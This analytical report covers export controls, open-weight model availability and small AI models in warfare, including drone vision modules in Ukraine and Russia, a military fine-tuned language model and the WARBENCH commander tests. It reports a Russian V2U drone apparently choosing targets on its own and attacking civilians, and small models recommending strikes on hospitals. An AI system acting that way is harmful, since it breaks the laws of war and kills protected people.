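Governments can also cut off access to a teacher model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Such a cutoff affects a developer who wants to distill a closed model more suddenly than a chip shortage does.

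### If fewer open models appear

Nobody can switch off a model that other people have already downloaded. If Zhipu and Moonshot published nothing in 2027, their existing models would work as well as they do now, and users could keep adapting them to new data. But users would miss the improvements that new models would have brought.

If new open-weight models arrived every 12 months instead of every 6, the newest one would be 6 months old on average instead of 3. The frontier has been advancing by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so users would be an extra 3.5 points behind on average. That is less than half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A small firm that uses a model to read invoices would hardly notice, but a security team that has to keep up with attackers might.

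Besides chips, funding and company strategy could slow these releases. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight companies to run short of money, possibly before the end of 2026, which would affect their models three to nine months later. Companies also change their minds about openness. Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed.

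Governments without their own frontier developers have the most reason to worry about this. Woodward and Rogoyski think such countries can run models on their own hardware but cannot train them at the frontier. They recommend open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to American ones, but warn that this hedge is more politically exposed than people assume.

However, more developers release small open models than large ones. Several of these developers are American companies with plenty of chips, and Chinese companies can still download their small models.

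Chinese companies could also train their own small models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese company that rented 750 H200s abroad, just under the limit in the November 2026 rule, could do that much in about three weeks at 40% of the chips' top speed. OpenAI probably benefited from what it had learned from larger models, so a newcomer might need several attempts.

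The company could use Kimi K3, which needs only a small fraction of those chips, as a teacher. Small models could keep improving this way for some time without any new releases, until they had learned most of what a model of their size can learn from the best existing teachers.

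## Small models in military use and the chips they need

Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that run small AI models on chips too slow to be covered by the main US export thresholds. These drones are the strongest real-world evidence that chip controls miss small models. But most of the processors, even those in Russian drones, come from American companies, and recognizing a truck is much easier for a model than advising a commander.

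### Ukraine's vision models

Most of the models that guide Ukrainian drones on their final approach started as free open-source models, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Engineers retrain them on classified combat data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, explains that developers prefer small models because they run fast on inexpensive chips and are quick to retrain. Gupta and Reddie cite these models, which have about a thousandth as many parameters as the smallest language models, against the "LLM Mirage".

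Ukrainian companies often sell a single function, such as navigation or target recognition, as a module that is smaller than a bar of soap and fits many kinds of drone. The German company Quantum Systems, which has more than 500 Vector reconnaissance drones in Ukraine, uses Nvidia's Jetson Orin.

CSIS reports that automated navigation raised the share of strikes that succeed from 10–20% to 70–80%, so units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high ones. If they are roughly right, an army can afford to pay a lot for the chip. If a drone costs $500 and succeeds 15% of the time, for example, each success costs about $3,300. A module that raises the rate to 75% would save the army money at any price below $2,000. Sanctions that only double or triple the price of a cheap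 module wouldn't deter such a buyer.

Volunteers and private companies labeled the Ukrainian defense ministry's footage for use as training data. Zvook, a network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of weapon, and then updates all its stations remotely. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) says AI drones also require "significant computing power" to develop. Small vision models, however, need far less than a frontier developer would use.

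Analyzing video away from the front takes more hardware. The ministry's Avengers team runs some of its automated analysis only on the footage that people find hardest to read, because the analysis uses so much computing power. If a small vision model needs 50 billion operations per frame and each video stream has 30 frames per second, a chip that sustains 120 trillion operations per second can handle 80 streams, so 10,000 streams need 125 chips. High-resolution footage might need ten times as many. US rules don't stop Ukraine from buying that many chips, so money is more likely to be the limit.

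Weight and power often limit which chips a drone can carry. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) summarizes a Kyiv Independent investigation, which found that hardware more than software kept full autonomy "well out of reach". An H100 draws up to 700 watts and needs a server, which no small drone can carry. Newer manufacturing processes generally produce chips that do more calculation per watt, so leading-edge chips are useful to drone designers, though data center accelerators are not.

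Onboard AI was also still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year and produced about 2 million drones in total.

### The Lancet and its cheaper rival

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and then dives into a target. In December 2023, Faragasso studied published images of captured Lancets for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The resulting report, *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, lists a Jetson TX2, an Nvidia module from 2017, among the parts. According to Asia Times, the module draws 7.5 watts and has 8 gigabytes of memory. Its top speed is about 1.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than a 700th of the H100's.

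Russia launched roughly 400 Lancets in September 2025, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. At that rate, a year's supply would need 4,800 modules. If all were TX2s, their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of six or seven H100s. Limits on a country's total compute can't block such a small amount, and smugglers only have to move a few thousand modules the size of a credit card.

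It is unclear how much the AI contributes. Faragasso says the module lets the Lancet seek and track targets by itself. But Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that in footage of widely publicized strikes on fast naval drones, a human operator appeared to be controlling the final approach. A Lancet operator has described an aid called "Ira" that takes over near the end of the flight. CSIS traced the name to software that the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, also uses in its civilian drones for tasks such as spotting fires.

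Russia uses a much cheaper drone, the Molniya, far more often than the Lancet. It launched about 2,200 of one version in the same month. The Molniya began as a garage project and cost about $300 in its basic form, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. All the mass-produced versions can keep following an object an operator has selected, even if they lose the radio signal, but the software can't tell a tank from a tractor. This very simple AI needs a less capable chip than the Lancet's does.

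The V2U, another Russian drone, does much more with a Jetson Orin. CSIS thinks the V2U is likely fully autonomous, meaning it searches for and chooses targets without an operator. In May 2025, a group of seven V2Us reportedly detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, and attacked there. The Insider reports that a later strike killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians.

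The V2U's ability to choose targets doesn't necessarily contradict the Kyiv Independent's finding, because a drone can choose targets badly. A drone maker quoted by the newspaper compared the problem to self-driving cars, which people can't yet fully trust. An army that tolerates mistakes may still send a drone with too little computing on board, and more of the people the drone kills may be civilians.

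Russia has done all this with very little of the compute that frontier development needs. Its national AI strategy puts the country's computing capacity at 0.073 exaflops and aims for 1 exaflop, or a billion billion operations per second, by 2030. The 0.073 exaflops equals about 74 H100s if the strategy counts 16-bit operations, or about 1,100 if it counts 64-bit operations. The figure may leave out some private and military computers, but even ten times as much would be tiny by frontier standards. Instead of developing frontier models, Russian developers adapt foreign open-weight ones, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek.

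### American processors on Chinese boards

CSIS counted 705 AI-relevant components in Russian unmanned systems. American companies supplied 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. China supplied less than 9% of the total.

Most of the foreign components in the V2U are Chinese, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. The small computer that runs the AI also comes from a Chinese company, but it uses an Nvidia processor.

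This could mean that no good Chinese substitute exists, or only that Russian engineers prefer Nvidia while they can get it. Manufacturing is probably not the main obstacle, since SMIC can match the 8-nanometer process Samsung uses to make the Jetson Orin's processor. If each silicon wafer yielded 60 working chips, 50,000 drones would need only about 830 wafers a year, which SMIC could make room for even though its production lines are full. Switching would still take time, because someone would have to design the module, and drone makers would have to rewrite and retest software that now depends on Nvidia's tools.

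Western parts have never stopped reaching Russia. In *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones*, Daly (2026) reports that Russia still gets components within months of their production. Ukrainian military intelligence identified 62 electronic components in the Lancet and a similar drone, most of them foreign, and concluded that Russia could still obtain even AI modules (UNN, *The GUR confirmed Lancet debris during a Russian attack*). Faragasso found several of the Lancet's parts for sale on Alibaba.com.

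Cutting off Western components still disrupts Russian production and forces manufacturers into workarounds that lower quality, according to Ruzic (2026) in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article that generally plays down the importance of technology. Ruzic gives no figure for lost output. Faragasso called the Nvidia modules a possible choke point because few companies make anything like them. Tighter control would probably do the most harm in the months before Russian engineers had adapted to another chip.

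Ukraine assembled over 96% of the drones its forces used in 2024, but it has a similar problem with China, which bans the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine.

None of these studies covers the 2026 memory shortage, so its effect on drones can only be estimated. Jetson modules use ordinary memory, much like a phone's. If the 8 gigabytes in a TX2 cost $30 before the shortage and $60 during it, the increase would add less than 0.1% to the price of a Lancet. The same increase would add 10% to the price of a $300 Molniya, but the Molniya's simpler software probably needs much less memory. Rationing would be more serious than higher prices, because suppliers are unlikely to serve smugglers first.

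### A laptop model against GPT-5

Language models are a harder test of whether small models are good enough. EdgeRunner AI, an American company, makes software that runs language models on soldiers' own devices. Armies have good reason to want this because an enemy can destroy a data center or cut the network, and secrecy rules keep classified information off public networks.

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model adapted from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The team used other language models to turn military documents into 1.6 million question-and-answer records. One model summarized each document, a second wrote questions and answers, and a third discarded or corrected the bad ones.

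If each record had 200 tokens, ten passes through the data would come to 3.2 billion tokens. Since gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, training on them would take about 7 × 10^19 operations, or a week on one chip that sustains 120 trillion operations per second. EdgeRunner made more than 40 training runs, most of them with a single pass, so the whole project might have taken one chip a month or two. OpenAI used about 8,000 times as much compute to train the original model as the week-long run would have needed.

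The company then compared its model with GPT-5, at the time one of the best models in the world. Three US Army officers checked three of the four tests, and a former Army cyber expert wrote the other one from scratch. A separate language model graded the answers. With both models set to a medium amount of reasoning, the results were:

| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner 20B's errors compared with GPT-5's | Result |
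|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and other combat arms | 180 | 27% fewer | Tie |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 32% more | Tie |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Win |

Across the four tests and three levels of reasoning, EdgeRunner 20B won three comparisons, tied seven and lost two. A tie means that the difference could be due to chance, and the cyber test is so short that even 39% more errors counts as a tie. The evidence that the models perform equally well is good for general military knowledge but much weaker for medicine and cyber operations.

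All the authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which benefits if armies believe the result. They report military error rates only relative to other results and keep the questions secret for national security reasons, although members of the US military and civil servants can ask to audit them. The general test also favors their model, because the company used a version of the same process to produce the test and the training data. It removed questions that overlapped closely, but the model had still been trained for this kind of test. In practice, a soldier with a network connection could give GPT-5 the relevant manual, which might well reverse the result.

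The speed figures are easier to accept. On an RTX 5090 gaming card, gpt-oss-20b generates 262 tokens per second, compared with 155 for GPT-5 through OpenAI's online service. On a MacBook Air, it generates 23, which is fast enough for one reader.

### Small models as commanders

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *WARBENCH* that small models did much worse than larger ones. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries and places. In each scenario, the model plays a tactical commander and writes a plan. Three large language models judged the plans using checklists that military law experts had drawn up from the laws of war.

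Li and colleagues tested nine models. The three frontier models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made lawful recommendations 85–92% of the time. Three large open-weight models did so 76–82% of the time. The other three had only 3 to 4 billion parameters and ran on a gaming laptop:

| Model | Lawful recommendations at 16 bits | At 4 bits | Average time at 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
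| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% | 31 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% | 29 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% | 27 seconds | 17 seconds |

The worst small model broke the law in 69% of cases before quantization and over 90% afterward. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects such places. Their plans were also poor in military terms. They scored about 0.2 for decision quality on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84.

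The judges were among the six large models tested, so they may have preferred plans that resembled their own. In a check on 27 scenarios, however, models that used the experts' checklists agreed with human experts 89% of the time on average. Bias from the judges could hardly explain a gap as wide as 31% to 92%.

Li and colleagues also set a limit of five seconds per decision, which even the 4-bit models met in less than 15% of scenarios. This is weaker evidence about chips than it seems, because better software could probably make the models much faster on the same laptop. The 4-bit versions were only about one and a half times as fast as the 16-bit ones, but would have been nearly four times as fast if memory bandwidth had limited their speed. Five seconds is also an odd limit for a written plan, since a drone that has to react that quickly would use a vision model. The paper gives no times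 for the large models, so they may not have met the limit either.

### Why the two results differ

EdgeRunner's tests mostly measure knowledge of the manuals, which fine-tuning teaches well. A WARBENCH scenario requires a model to weigh terrain, forces, civilians and legal limits together, and to notice a legal problem that nobody has pointed out. Li and colleagues also used general models as released, without any military or legal training.

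Size probably matters as much. EdgeRunner 20B has five to seven times as many parameters as the small models in WARBENCH, two of which date from 2024. The laptop could have run a larger model, because its graphics chip had 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for a 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. WARBENCH therefore shows how badly very small models do at this job, but not how well the best model that fits on a laptop would do.

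The damage from quantization also depends on the model. *On Accelerating Edge AI* (Sander, Dasari and colleagues, 2025) compares image-recognition models before and after compression to a quarter of their size. The accuracy of a 14-megabyte model fell from 72% to 64%, while a 178-megabyte model lost only 0.2 percentage points. When developers trained the smaller model to adjust to the lower precision, its accuracy was 71%. Language models may behave differently, but the pattern is consistent with the results from EdgeRunner and from Li and colleagues. Both groups compressed their models after training, but EdgeRunner's model was larger, and OpenAI had already released the original with many of its parameters at 4 bits.

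Neither study included a 20-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on the laws of war and tested on realistic scenarios. Such a model might do much better than the ones in WARBENCH. Asking models to reason before they answered raised the share of lawful recommendations by about 4 percentage points on average, but Qwen3.5-4B still reached only 42%. Until someone tests a fine-tuned model of that size, small language models look unsafe for deciding whom to attack, though adequate for looking up information.

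### Institutions and the speed of change

Ruzic argues that armies differ less in their technology than in how fast they learn to use it. Western weapons programs typically take five to ten years to go from concept to use, he writes, while the engineers behind the Lancet respond to complaints from the front within weeks. On this view, the US military could have the best chips and models and still lose because it fielded them too late.

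His main case is the Lancet, which he credits to constraints that made Russia put speed and cost ahead of perfection. But the 77.7% hit rate he cites is a Russian claim. Outside trackers count strikes largely from published video, and an army has little reason to publish video of its misses.

Lancet drones can be worth their cost even at a lower hit rate. If a Lancet costs $50,000 and only one in five hits anything, each hit costs $250,000, which is still cheap when the target is an air-defense launcher worth several million dollars.

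The bigger problem is that Ruzic picked a successful company. Kronshtadt, another Russian drone maker, worked under the same sanctions. It promised swarms of cooperating drones, but nobody has confirmed seeing them in combat, and Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its Orion drone. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy, according to CSIS. Ukraine can buy Nvidia's modules legally and adapts at least as fast as Russia, so a shortage of chips doesn't seem to be what makes an army innovative. Comparing Kronshtadt with ZALA Aero does support Ruzic's more general point about institutions, since Kronshtadt depended on government contracts, while ZALA Aero had civilian customers and years of their data.

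CSIS considers training soldiers the decisive factor in turning Russia's new systems into fighting power. Volunteers in Russia set up drone schools before the army had proper courses of its own. Ukrainian soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

Ruzic's evidence is weaker for China, whose procurement is so opaque that he has to infer how it works from exercises and published doctrine. His argument also assumes a continued supply of chips. He acknowledges that scarcity can degrade an army's capabilities when it cuts off critical technology. Institutions look like the main limit in Ukraine partly because both sides can get all or nearly all the Jetsons they need.

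### What the Chinese military wants advanced chips for

The Chinese military wants better chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) draws on a study of thousands of the military's procurement documents by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Bresnick works. The documents include requests for American chips, some of them under export controls. They make it hard to believe the repeated claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the Chinese military isn't interested in his company's products.

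A request doesn't prove that the buyer needs the chip. An engineer may ask for Nvidia because the software is familiar, and many of the requests involve small sums and short deadlines, which suggests that they are for experiments. Bresnick thinks that much computer vision doesn't require advanced chips, but that combining data from many sensors, running and training large language models, and helping commanders make decisions do. That largely agrees with the evidence from Ukraine, where almost everything the drones run is computer vision.

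Help with decisions may be especially valuable to China. Chinese strategists worry that their inexperienced officers would fall behind in a fast-moving war, and the military has asked for systems that assess a situation, plan operations and predict an enemy's moves. WARBENCH suggests that large models have their clearest advantage in this kind of work but aren't yet good enough at it. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the information in a scenario with contradictory reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to believe one report and ignore the other. A military can already use existing models to find trucks in drone footage, but it has to wait for better frontier models to get a trustworthy adviser.

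Running a large model for military staff takes few chips by civilian standards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 8 bits per parameter, fits in the memory of 13 Huawei Ascend 910Cs. If the military put 16 of these chips at each of 1,000 sites, it would need 16,000, which is a lot for an army but much less than a national chatbot requires. A government can also give its military first claim on scarce chips, so the military might never face the shortage that made Alibaba ration its coding tools.

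Export controls can still affect the Chinese military through training, because the military relies on models from civilian companies. DeepSeek appears repeatedly in the procurement documents, and Bresnick notes that it trains its models on American hardware. Delaying DeepSeek can therefore delay the military's planning tools, even if the military itself uses no restricted chips. Bresnick describes the controls as a way to give the Pentagon more time, and doesn't expect them to hold back China's military AI in every area.
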